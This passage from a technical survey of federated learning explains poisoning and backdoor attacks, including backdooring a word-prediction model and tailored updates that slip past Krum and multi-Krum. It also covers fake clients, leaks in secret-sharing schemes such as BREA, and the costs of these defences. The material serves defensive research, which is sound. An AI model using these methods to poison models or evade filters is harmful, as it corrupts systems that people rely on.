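The stricter version of FedGT nearly eliminated the attack but lost some accuracy because it also excluded honest clients. Neither version works when there are many attackers, because if every group contains one, every test comes back positive and no client can be cleared. The design also suits a few hospitals or banks that take part in every round better than millions of phones that take part only occasionally.

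*SMTFL* (2025) tests clients over several rounds. All members of a group get the same score, depending on whether their combined update helped or harmed the model. In later rounds, the server can put them in different groups, so that honest clients' scores recover while attackers keep lowering the scores of the groups they join.

### Fake identities and unusual clients

Exclusion works only if the excluded client can't come back under another name. In FPP, a new client starts with a perfect reputation, so an attacker gains more by registering again than by behaving well. Giving newcomers a low reputation would prevent this but also penalize honest people with new phones. Raj P V and colleagues describe attacks with such fake identities, or sybils, as a prominent form of collusion. Bhaskar and colleagues leave these attacks to future work.

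An attacker can also get around random selection by registering fake clients. To make up 20% of a population with 100,000 honest clients, the attacker has to register 25,000 fake ones, and Lotto will then select them in proportion to their share. Jiang and colleagues argue that registration can make this too expensive, and point to certificates from the Hong Kong post office that require a personal identity document. This may suit banks better than a keyboard app, whose users might not want to show an identity card. As an alternative, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests having secure hardware in each device prove that the device is running the correct program. This would detect simulated phones but not real phones with mislabelled photos.

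Excluding clients for many rounds can also harm honest clients with unusual data more than a filter that drops a single update. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on photos of skin lesions, divided unevenly among 15 clients. When five clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles, the stricter version cut the attack's success rate from 38.7% to 17.7%. But it excluded so many honest clients that accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, fell from 60.3% with no defence to 54.9%. The version that excluded only the estimated number of attackers did better overall, with an attack success rate of 22.7% and an accuracy of 61.4%.

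In some runs, excluding unusual honest clients made the model more accurate on the test photos. Such clients may still have something to contribute, as a hospital with rare cases may be the only source of examples of them. Oort would favour this hospital because the model's high loss on its data suggests a lot is left to learn. The rule by Bhaskar and colleagues would treat the same hospital as a suspect if the loss stayed high.

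## Which poisoning attacks still get through?

A filter such as multi-Krum rejects updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker's success depends largely on how closely its updates resemble honest ones. Random vectors are the easiest to spot, updates trained on wrong labels are harder, and updates designed to evade the server's filter are the hardest.

### Random vectors and flipped labels

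BREA's tests used only random vectors, and RFLPA's used mostly random vectors and flipped labels. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tested both attacks on a network that recognizes MNIST digits, with 20 attackers among 100 participants. With Krum, the network misclassified 11% of digits without an attack and 10% under either attack.

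The random updates came from a normal distribution fitted to the honest updates, so they weren't extreme, and Krum may well have picked some. But such an update has the same average as an honest one, so it does no more harm.

Flipping labels pushes the model in a wrong direction but gives the attacker little control over the resulting update. Mislabelling more data strengthens the push, but it also makes the update longer and so easier to detect. The attack can still do harm. On tissue images from cancer patients, it raised Krum's error rate from 29% to 43%.

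### Backdoors

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model replacement, the attack that scales up a backdoored model. The attack made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round. The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards and then slowly faded, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Backdoors planted late in training lasted much longer, because honest updates no longer overwrote them.

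The scaling factor in these experiments was 100, which makes the update easy to spot if the server can measure it. Scaling may also matter less than these experiments suggest. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying backdoored models by 5 or 10 made the backdoor only slightly more reliable and lowered the model's accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic.

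Krum makes the attack easier because it applies a single update unchanged, so the attacker no longer has to scale its own. Late in training, honest updates scatter around zero. An attacker can submit a backdoored model very close to the current one, which puts its update in the middle of the scatter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum was likely to choose the update of an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them. They consider multi-Krum similarly vulnerable, although the attacker then has to scale its update somewhat.

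Limiting the length of updates worked better. With a limit and some added noise, the attacker needed to control about 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. In one test, the limit blocked the attack on five of the ten trigger sentences. But limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack completely also made the word predictor much less accurate.

### Why a small shift looks typical

The weakness that helps the backdoor attacker follows from how distances behave in long vectors. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around a common mean, with a standard deviation of σ in each of their d entries. When two independent values are subtracted, their variances add up, so the squared difference between two honest entries is 2σ² on average. Over the whole update, this gives

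squared distance between two honest updates ≈ 2dσ²

Now suppose an attacker sends the mean plus zσ in every entry. This update has no random scatter of its own. Its squared difference from an honest entry is σ² for the honest participant's scatter plus z²σ² for the shift:

squared distance from the false update to an honest one ≈ dσ²(1 + z²)

Whenever z is below 1, the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. For example, if σ is 0.01 and d is 10,000, two honest updates have a squared distance of about 2. A false update shifted by half a standard deviation (z = 0.5) has a squared distance of only 1.25 from each of them, so it looks more typical than any honest update.

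Chance rarely protects the honest participants, because a squared distance over a million entries typically differs from its average by only about 0.14% if the entries vary independently. The attack also works when some entries have a larger spread than others, because the attacker can shift each entry in proportion to its own spread.

Several attackers can go further by all sending the same update, since the distances between their copies are zero. With 40 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its 26 nearest neighbours. For a false update, 11 of these are copies at distance zero and the other 15 are honest, so its score is 15dσ²(1 + z²). If z is above 1, an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is 52dσ². Krum selects the false update as long as z is below about 1.57.

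This is consistent with Krum's guarantee, which in this setting requires the true gradient to be about 26 times as long as the typical error, σ√d. When that requirement is met, the shift, which has length zσ√d, is at most about 6% as long as the gradient. But real training often doesn't meet it, and late in training the shift can be longer than the gradient.

### Attacks fitted to the filter

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) designed an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker first lets its own devices train honestly and uses their updates to estimate the mean and spread of each entry in an update, so it never has to see anyone else's. It then sends the mean plus a small multiple of the spread.

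Baruch and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photos with 51 participants and evenly distributed data. Without an attack, it reached 59.6% accuracy. In one test, 20% of participants shifted every entry by one standard deviation. In another, 24% planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the image, keeping each entry within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean:

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy from the shift | Triggered images misread |
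|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Every filter did worse than no filter. Averaging dilutes the shift, so 20% of participants can move the average by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum applies the whole shift if it picks a false update. A loss of 66% leaves an accuracy of about 20%, roughly what the model reached in a separate test where every participant shifted its update by the same amount. This suggests that Krum picked a false update in nearly every round. Plain averaging is not a solution either, because one huge update defeats it.

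Fang and colleagues instead pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one it would otherwise have taken. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the largest push that still gets its update selected, and has its other devices send nearly identical updates to support it. This raised the digit network's error rate from 11% to 75% when the attacker knew only its own devices' data, and to 77% when it knew everyone's updates. With the same limited knowledge, the attacker did less damage to the trimmed mean (from 6% to 14%) and the median (from 6% to 28%).

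Both studies attacked Krum itself, but the private schemes use multi-Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, tested multi-Krum with attackers making up 20% of participants. Their tailored attack searches for the largest shift that still gets all the false updates past the filter. A second attack, Min-Max, works without knowledge of the filter. It makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the false update closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other.

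The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy multi-Krum lost when attackers could see only their own devices' data. Purchase consists of shopping records, and FEMNIST of characters handwritten by 3,400 people:

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Tailored | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 3.3 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| Purchase | 91.9% | 1.7 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
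| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 19.7 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 31.7 |
| FEMNIST | 86.6% | 10.2 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum on some datasets. On Purchase, the tailored attack lowered Krum's accuracy by 60.8 points, to the level of random guessing. But multi-Krum still lost half its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on FEMNIST.

### What uneven data changes

FEMNIST is the only dataset in that table with naturally uneven data, because each participant holds one person's handwriting. Uneven data help an attacker by widening the spread of honest updates. If the random choice of training examples gives an entry a standard deviation of 0.01 and differences between users contribute 0.02, the combined spread is √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022. An attacker with the same z can then push the entry more than twice as far as if users' data were alike. Larger batches reduce only the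 spread that comes from the random choice of examples.

A wider spread also makes it harder to tell an attacker from an unusual user. The attacker builds the false update around everyone's average, so it looks more typical than any real user's update. Raising the filter's tolerance to keep unusual users also lets attackers make larger shifts, while lowering it removes the users whose data is least represented in the training.

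FEMNIST also has more classes than MNIST, so a comparison between the two doesn't isolate the effect of uneven data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore varied the unevenness of MNIST and Purchase while keeping everything else the same. Every attack they tried did more damage as the data became more uneven, against both multi-Krum and the median. Fang and colleagues found the same for the trimmed mean and the median. For Krum, the damage from their attack fluctuated without a clear trend, perhaps because there was little accuracy left to lose.

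Krum on FEMNIST is an exception. When the attackers knew only their own data, the tailored attack lowered its accuracy by only 2.9 points and Min-Max by only 1.1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that people's updates differ so much that Min-Max can place its false updates far from the honest ones, where Krum easily discards them. But this robustness came with lower accuracy when there was no attack, only 69.3% compared with 86.6% for multi-Krum.

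### How many attackers are realistic?

These experiments gave the attacker about a fifth of all participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is far too many for a large deployment. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software, rent a network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app, but would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

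They estimate that a realistic attacker can alter the updates of at most 0.01% of clients, or the training data of at most 0.1%. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would still cost $2.5 million. They then measured the accuracy of plain averaging, with no filter, at these levels:

| Data | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
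| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is a generous reading of the last column, since a ten-point loss on FEMNIST would be serious for a commercial product, and they describe losses of a few points as significant. Their case for simple defences is better supported. When 1% of participants were attackers, ten to a hundred times what they consider the realistic maximum, existing robust rules lost less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting the length of updates protected the model as well as the more sophisticated rules did.

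The argument covers only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor needs far fewer devices. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 attackers among 80,000 participants (0.01%) were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. The test used plain averaging, however, and a limit on the length of updates would have made the attack much harder.

It also assumes that the operator keeps out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares Houmansadr as an author with the earlier paper, points out that less protected systems may not manage this. Free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer, so fake clients could make up more than 10% of the population. Fake clients have no real data, which weakens their attacks, but the paper describes a hybrid attacker that hacks a few real devices and uses a generative model to produce data like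 theirs for many fake clients. Mozaffari and colleagues consider home cameras and wi-fi routers likely targets.

The third limit is that the estimates reflect the attacks known at the time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because the attackers coordinated only within each round, so malicious updates from different rounds could partly cancel out. Pushing the model in a consistent direction throughout training avoids this and requires no knowledge of honest updates. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a poisoning attack designed for the realistic settings proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023), one attacker among 100 clients was enough to undermine defences that compare updates by similarity.

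Small groups of institutions differ because one compromised member makes up a large share of the participants, such as 10% in a group of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in such groups, even with plain averaging. They consider altered updates unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An experiment on image classifiers can't test this judgement about how institutions behave.

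### The same filters on hidden updates

Cryptography lets a server filter updates without reading them, but it doesn't make the filter any better. BREA and ByzSecAgg compute the same distances that a server would compute on readable updates, so hiding the updates doesn't stop a false one that would otherwise get past multi-Krum.

BREA's main experiments had 40 participants, allowed for 12 attackers and kept 13 updates. If all 12 attackers send the same update with z below 1, then by the calculation above, multi-Krum should keep all 12 malicious updates and one honest one. The result would then move by 12/13 of the attackers' shift, compared with 12/40 for a plain average of all 40 updates. Keeping more updates would dilute the attack, but the condition N ≥ 2A + m + 3 allows this only if the system tolerates fewer attackers.

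Secret shares stop attackers from seeing honest updates, but the protection is limited because attackers can use their own devices to estimate what they need. On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack lowered accuracy under multi-Krum by 36.8 points when the attackers knew every honest update and by 35.3 points when they didn't.

BREA also gives attackers feedback they wouldn't normally get, because the server announces whose updates it selected. An attacker can start with a small shift, increase it until the server stops selecting its update, and then go back a step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a similar way to find a secret length limit by sacrificing one device.

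RFLPA scores updates by their angle to a reference, which leaves a different gap for attackers. An update at 45 degrees to the reference still gets a trust score of 0.71. The attacker can choose the direction of the part at right angles to the reference, and that part is 0.71 times as long as the reference. Honest updates may score much lower, since they were almost at right angles to one another in the word-prediction experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. If honest participants typically score 0.1, one attacker scoring 0.71 has as much weight as about seven of them. The attacker doesn't know the reference, but it may be able to estimate its direction from recent changes in the shared model.

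Systems that check only length, such as ELSA and ACORN, also accept the small shift. If the shift is unrelated to the direction of the mean, a false update with z below 1 is shorter than a typical honest one, because it lacks the random scatter of honest updates. But these systems average all accepted updates, which dilutes the shift. For a phone service with very few attackers, a length limit may therefore be better than private multi-Krum.

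### Attacks and defences in 2026

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious participants that decide separately in each round whether to attack, so the proportion of false updates keeps changing. A server that always expects 20% attackers removes honest updates in rounds with fewer and keeps false ones in rounds with more. BREA has the same problem because it fixes A in advance. *XFED* (2026) studies attackers who don't collude. This can work because, according to the distance calculation, an attacker needs no accomplices if it keeps z below 1.

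Noise that participants add for privacy can also hide an attack. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor attack on systems that use such noise, which succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, including multi-Krum.

Several defences, unlike Krum, make use of the fact that false updates tend to deviate in the same direction. An earlier filter of this kind, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, its worst loss under attack was 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for multi-Krum. However, its theoretical guarantee assumes evenly distributed data.

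Zhang and colleagues project the updates onto the two directions of greatest variation and look for dense clusters there. They use artificial points to connect the main cluster with honest but unusual updates nearby, so that fewer honest participants are excluded. The server needs at least two participants it knows are honest, which is easier to arrange among hospitals than among anonymous phones.

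A private scheme could in principle use either method without new cryptography. BREA's server already has the distances between all pairs of updates, which determine how the updates are arranged relative to one another. The server could use these distances to calculate each update's position along the main directions, then request the sum of the updates it selects.

*FedSurrogate* (2026) focuses on the layers of the network where the backdoor signal is strongest. When it flags a participant, it replaces only those layers of the participant's update with the same layers from the most similar trusted participant. This would also work with secret shares, because the holders can compute distances for selected layers and add up different layers from different participants. But the server would have to recover separate distances for those layers and would need a private way to identify them.

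## What does the server still learn about each participant?

Secret shares hide the updates, but a server can't filter updates it knows nothing about, so most schemes give it some information about individuals by design. With 40 participants, the server learns:

| Scheme | About individual updates | About the group |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | nothing | sum of all updates |
| BREA, ByzSecAgg | 780 distances | sum of the selected updates |
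| RFLPA | 40 trust scores | weighted sum |
| ByITFL, LoByITFL | nothing | weighted sum |

RFLPA's server learns slightly more than the participants' trust scores. An update's trust score is zero whenever its cosine with the reference is negative, but the server recovers the cosine first, so it also learns how strongly the update points away from the reference. The security theorem by Mai and colleagues accounts only for the scores and the weighted sum.

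The distances in BREA and ByzSecAgg reveal more. They show which participants have similar updates, and so probably similar data, and whose data are unusual.

### Locating an update from its distances

Distances alone don't place any update. Moving, turning or mirroring all 40 updates together would leave all 780 distances the same. But a server that knows some of the updates can use them as landmarks. Suppose updates have two entries, and three accomplices tell the server that they sent (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The squared distances from these to a victim's update (x, y) are 10, 18 and 2:

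1. The first distance means x² + y² = 10, and the second means (x − 4)² + y² = 18. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 8x − 16 = −8, so x = 1.
2. Since x² + y² = 10, y is either 3 or −3.
3. The third distance means x² + (y − 2)² = 2. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves 4y − 4 = 8, so y = 3.

Each further landmark adds one equation, but a long update has far more unknowns. In the network with 199,210 parameters, a server that knew the other 39 updates would have 38 such equations, plus the length of the part of the update they don't determine. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *PriRoAgg* that distances may help a curious server reconstruct updates, but the server could reconstruct only a small part of a long update this way.

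Accomplices can choose which part of the victim's update to expose. The accomplice at (4, 0) exposes the first entry because its update differs from (0, 0) only there. In a model whose input records which words a text contains, accomplices could test whether the victim had typed particular words. With T = 7, as in BREA's main experiments, seven accomplices could test six words, or a few more by packing several small entries into one distance like the digits of a number. Eight accomplices could restore the whole update from their shares, without using the distances.

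Short updates are less protected. Egger and Bitar fine-tuned a language model with 15 participants who each shared only five slopes. If the server knew six participants' slopes, it could normally calculate everyone else's from the distances.

BREA (So et al.) offers no guarantee against such attacks because its paper excludes collusion between the server and participants. ByzSecAgg (Jahani-Nezhad et al.) protects against a server colluding with up to T participants, but its guarantee doesn't cover the information the filter needs, which includes the distances.

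### What the rest of the polynomial reveals

In the earlier example with the updates 5 and 2, BREA's server needed only the squared distance, 9, but it decoded the whole polynomial 9 + 7x + 16x², which equals (3 − 4x)² modulo 31.

The other two coefficients don't help a server that works alone. It can't tell whether the difference between the updates is 3 or −3, because 3 − 4x and −3 + 4x have the same square. The same argument works for updates with many entries. Rotating all the updates and random vectors together changes none of the coefficients, and the rotated random vectors are just as likely as the original ones.

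If one share holder colludes with the server, the server can tell whether the difference is 3 or −3, even though T = 1 should protect against one colluder. The first holder's shares of the two updates were 8 and 9, so the line must equal −1 at x = 1. The two possible lines are then 3 − 4x and −3 + 2x. The square of the second is 9 + 19x + 4x² modulo 31, which doesn't match the decoded parabola, so the difference is 3. If the server had learned only the parabola's constant term, 9, both lines would still be possible.

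With T = 7, each polynomial has 15 coefficients. Seven accomplices already know its values at their own points, so decoding it gives them and the server eight new numbers for each pair, though the filter needs only one.

ByzSecAgg's random polynomials prevent this, except when each update stays in one piece (K = 1), because the scheme then leaves them out. Including them would prevent it there too, and would add little traffic when updates are long, since their shares are single numbers for each pair.

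### Reading updates from their commitments

BREA's commitments are a more serious leak because they can expose entire updates without any accomplices. They contain no randomness, so anyone can test guesses against them. If entries lie between −1 and 1 and q is 1,024, rounding leaves only 2,049 possible values. An observer can compute a table of the commitments to all these values once, then look up every commitment that participants publish. For 40 participants and 199,210 parameters, this takes about 8 million lookups, which a laptop can easily handle. Both the server and other participants can do this, because everyone receives the commitments. A larger prime doesn't help, because the number of possible values stays the same.

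The privacy proof by So and colleagues misses this because it assumes that nobody can compute discrete logarithms, and then leaves the commitments out of what colluders see. The assumption is reasonable when the exponent is chosen at random from a huge range, but not when it has only 2,049 possible values.

There seems to be no published demonstration of this attack on BREA, but cryptographers know the underlying weakness well. *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified* (Das, Xiang and colleagues) calls Feldman's commitments "non-hiding" and says that existing encryption schemes designed for them can't be used for messages that are easy to guess.

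The usual remedy is the commitment by Pedersen, gˢ · hᵗ, which combines the secret s with a random number t. Take g = 7 and h = 250, modulo 311. A participant who commits to 5 with t = 2 publishes

7⁵ × 250² = 13 × 300 = 168

Testing guesses no longer reveals the number, because 0 with t = 25 also gives 168, and so does 1 with t = 8. But a participant who knew that 250 is 7¹¹ could calculate these alternatives and later claim to have committed to a different number.

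Several newer systems, including *zkFL* (2023), *Brave* (2024) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), use Pedersen commitments for updates or models. These commitments also keep the property that share checking needs, which is that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the secrets, with the sum of the random numbers as its t.

This protection would double the length of BREA's shares, but it would add little overhead to ByzSecAgg, which would need only one random number for each part of an update.

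### Subtracting one sum from another

Even if a scheme revealed only sums of updates, the server could recover one participant's update by subtracting two sums that differ only in whether that participant is included.

The server could get both sums in one round of BREA by announcing two lists of selected participants, even if each participant refuses to answer twice. With T = 7, any eight correct answers restore a sum, so the server could send one list to eight participants and the other to eight different ones. To prevent this, participants have to confirm that they all received the same list, for example by signing it as in SecAgg.

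A dishonest server could also use RFLPA's weights to uncover one participant's update, by announcing a trust score of 1 for the victim and 0.001 for everyone else. If some entry of the victim's update is 5 and the others' corresponding entries add up to 20, the weighted sum is 5.02, which rounds to 5. The theorem by Mai and colleagues covers servers that tamper with messages, but it doesn't rule out this attack, because it allows the server to learn the weighted sum whatever the scores are. To prevent the attack, participants would have to check that the announced scores are the ones they helped to compute.

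Subtraction works less well across rounds because the other participants' updates change. Suppose the server selects the same 12 participants in two rounds and adds the victim in only one of them. If each update has a random error of typical length e, subtracting one sum from the other gives the victim's update plus an error of about √24 · e, or 4.9e. The server may still be able to answer a yes-or-no question about the victim's data, as in Nguyen and colleagues' two-round attack.

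### Limiting leaks with noise

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) points out that secret sharing protects participants' inputs to a calculation but not its output. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals by adding enough noise to hide any one person's contribution.

If the server or the participants add noise only to the final sum, the distances and trust scores remain exact, and differential privacy does not protect them. In local differential privacy, each participant limits the length of its update and adds noise before sharing it, which protects everything computed from the noisy update, including the distances and commitments. In central differential privacy, a trusted server adds the noise after combining the updates.

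Local noise can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose each participant limits its update to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry, far less than a strong privacy guarantee would require. With 199,210 parameters, the noise has a length of about 45. Averaging 10,000 updates reduces this to about 0.45, but averaging the 13 that BREA selects leaves it at about 12. In tests by Mai and colleagues without attackers, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 76% accuracy with plain averaging, 71% with central noise and 14% with local noise, compared with 10% for random guessing.

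The noise also makes it hard for the filter to detect malicious updates. In the same example, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 3,984, with chance variation of about 13. An attacker that sends an update three times the permitted length adds only about 9 to its squared distances, which is less than the chance variation. Central noise alone doesn't stop attackers either. When 30% of participants sent random updates, accuracy with central noise fell from 71% to 12%.

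Filters also need more noise than averages do. If 40 updates each have length at most 1, changing one person's data can move their average by at most 2/40. The same change can make Krum pick a different update and move the result by up to 2, so protecting Krum's result takes up to 40 times as much noise. For this reason, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that simply adding noise to a robust rule doesn't guarantee that training settles near a good model.

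Allouah and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy with CafCor, in which each pair of participants generates the same noise from a shared key. One adds it and the other subtracts it, as with SecAgg's masks, and each participant also adds some noise of its own. The server sees noisy updates instead of fully masked ones, so it can still filter them. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and gives less weight to those furthest along it. If malicious participants reveal their keys to the server, the noise shared between honest participants still remains in their updates. When few participants are malicious, CafCor comes close to the accuracy possible with a trusted server, although the experiments covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

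Attackers can also use cancelling noise. In the backdoor attack by Li and colleagues, malicious participants add noise that makes each update look like an honest noisy one but cancels out when the server combines the updates. The researchers tried several countermeasures, but each reduced the model's accuracy or weakened privacy.

Better algorithms might ease this conflict, but how much is still unclear. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) calls the conflict intrinsic, but also examines whether noise can sometimes offset the harm that robust rules do to a model's performance on new data. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) presents an algorithm that combines a robust rule with limits on update length and averaging over past rounds, and proves its guarantees under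 less restrictive assumptions than earlier work.

Combining noise with a filter can still help. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) simulated 20 banks and hospitals, five of them malicious, training a model to detect rare cases such as fraud. A trimmed mean with noise scored about four times as high on the rare cases as plain averaging did with or without noise. The trimmed mean scored even higher without noise, and its advantage over averaging shrank as the noise increased. The server in that system still receives each participant's update individually, and the paper leaves adding secure aggregation to future work.

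## Can phones and sensors afford these defences?

Masking an update adds little to what a device uploads, but comparing updates on secret shares can make the upload many times larger. For a digit classifier with 1.6 million parameters, the size Mai and colleagues used to measure RFLPA's overhead, an unprotected update takes 6.4 MB at four bytes per number.

### Where the costs come from

The table shows how resource use grows with the length of an update (d), the number of participants (N) and, for ByzSecAgg, the number of parts in an update (K). It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

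| | Participant sends | Server handles | Participant computes | Server computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | d + N | dN + N² | dN + N² | dN² |
| BREA | dN + N² | dN + N³ | dN² | dN + N³ |
| ByzSecAgg | dN/K + N² | dN/K + N³ | dN²/K + N² | dN/K + N³ |
| RFLPA | d + N | dN + N² | d + N² | d + N |

The entries for BREA come from So and colleagues, and those for RFLPA from Mai and colleagues. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues calculated the traffic of ByzSecAgg but not its computation, so its computation entries are derived from the steps of the protocol, as are all the entries for SecAgg.

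In SecAgg, each of N participants uploads one masked update of length d and sends keys and shares to the others, so its communication grows as d + N. Most of its computation goes into expanding N − 1 keys into masks as long as the update, which grows as dN, and some goes into splitting its secrets into shares, which grows as N². The server receives N masked updates and relays about N² shares. The server's computation grows as dN² only when many participants drop out and it has to regenerate their masks.

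In BREA, each participant sends every other participant a share as long as the update, for a total of dN, and reports about N²/2 distances to the server. Computing those distances takes d multiplications per pair, so the participant's computation grows as dN². The server has an N³ term in both columns because N participants each report distances for about N²/2 pairs, and a dN term because they also send it shares of the final sum.

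ByzSecAgg uses shorter shares, which divides the terms containing d by K. The other terms stay the same, because a distance is a single number regardless of how short the shares are.

RFLPA packs more entries into each polynomial as the group grows. In the efficiency tests, the number of entries per polynomial, K, was N/10, so N shares of length d/K add up to ten updates' worth of data whatever the group size. Comparing each update with one reference instead of with every other update removes the N³ term. The N² term that remains in each participant's work comes from re-sharing, in which each participant processes results from every participant about every participant.

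### SecAgg's small surcharge

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* describes an early version of SecAgg and reports that it transmits 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates openly when 1,024 participants each send about a million 16-bit numbers. With 16,384 participants and about 17 million numbers each, it transmits 1.98 times as much.

Most of the increase comes from longer entries, not from keys. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, and every masked entry has to be as long as an entry of the sum. That alone makes the update about 1.63 times as large (26/16). The rest of the increase is roughly 215 bytes for each other participant. With 40 participants and numbers that already take four bytes, SecAgg would add less than 9 KB to the 6.4 MB update.

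### A round of BREA with 40 phones

In BREA, each of 40 participants sends 39 shares of its update and one share of the final sum. Each share is 6.4 MB, the same size as the plain update, so each participant uploads 256 MB per round. The 780 pairwise distances add only 3 KB. At 44 megabits per second, which Jiang and colleagues took as the average speed of a mobile connection, the plain update uploads in just over a second and BREA's shares in 47 seconds.

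The formulas by So and colleagues leave out the commitments. With T = 7, each participant publishes eight commitments per parameter, or 51 MB at four bytes each. It also downloads everyone else's, a total of 2.0 GB, which takes six minutes. It then has to check the shares, which takes at least one exponentiation for each of the 62 million numbers it has received. If a processor core needs 50 microseconds for each, checking takes 52 minutes. Computing the distances takes 1.25 billion multiplications, which is modest work for a phone by comparison.

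Four bytes are also too few for security. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues require a prime with at least twice as many bits as the security level, so the usual 128-bit level needs a 256-bit prime. The shares use the same prime as the commitments, so every number in a share takes 32 bytes, and BREA's 256 MB becomes 2 GB. The same applies to ByzSecAgg and RFLPA as designed, so traffic figures based on four-byte numbers should be about eight times higher. SecAgg is not affected, because only its short keys need such large numbers.

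A participant also has to keep all the shares until the server announces which updates it has selected. A phone can store 256 MB in flash memory and process the shares a block at a time, so storage is a smaller obstacle than the traffic.

### Choosing K for 1,000 participants

ByzSecAgg saves traffic only when the group is larger, or has fewer attackers, than in BREA's main settings. If up to 100 of 1,000 participants are Byzantine, up to 100 collude and up to 200 drop out, K can be at most 200, which is (1,000 − 200 + 1)/2 − 100 − 100 rounded down.

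In BREA, a participant would send shares totalling 1,000 times the length of the model. In ByzSecAgg, the participant would send two sets of shares, each 1/K as long, so with K = 200 the total would be 2 × 1,000/200 = 10 times the length of the model.

The server's traffic, counted in numbers received, is

(1 + (2A + T)/K) · d + (T + A + K − ½) · N(N − 1)

The part with d is for the final sum and shrinks as K grows. The other part is for the distances and grows, because more parts mean a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more reports to recover. The server needs 2(K + T + A) − 1 reports for each of the 499,500 pairs. That is 443 reports per pair with K = 22, but 799 with K = 200. In this example the server's traffic is lowest at K = 22, with about 245 million numbers instead of 403 million. At four bytes per number:

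| K | Each participant sends | Server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in BREA) | 6.4 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 22 | 588 MB | 1.0 GB |
| 61 | 216 MB | 1.1 GB |
| 200 | 70 MB | 1.6 GB |

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues choose K to minimize the server's traffic plus that of one participant, which gives a K of about 61 here. But that sum counts only one of the 1,000 participants, and phones have slower connections than a data centre. Raising K from 22 to 200 adds 0.6 GB to the server's traffic and saves every phone more than 500 MB, so the larger value suits phones better.

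The server's saving from a small K is also uncertain, because the formula counts only the reports the server needs. If all 1,000 participants send their distances anyway, these take up 2.0 GB whatever K is. To get the saving, the server would have to tell surplus participants not to report.

With K = 200, ByzSecAgg needs 998 commitments per participant, or about 32 KB at 32 bytes each, whereas BREA would need 162 million commitments. Checking the shares is still slow, because the recipient must perform one exponentiation for each of the 8,000 entries in each share. Two sets of shares from 999 senders require 16 million exponentiations, which take 13 minutes at 50 microseconds each. Checking many shares in one combined calculation could shorten this.

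### RFLPA's measurements

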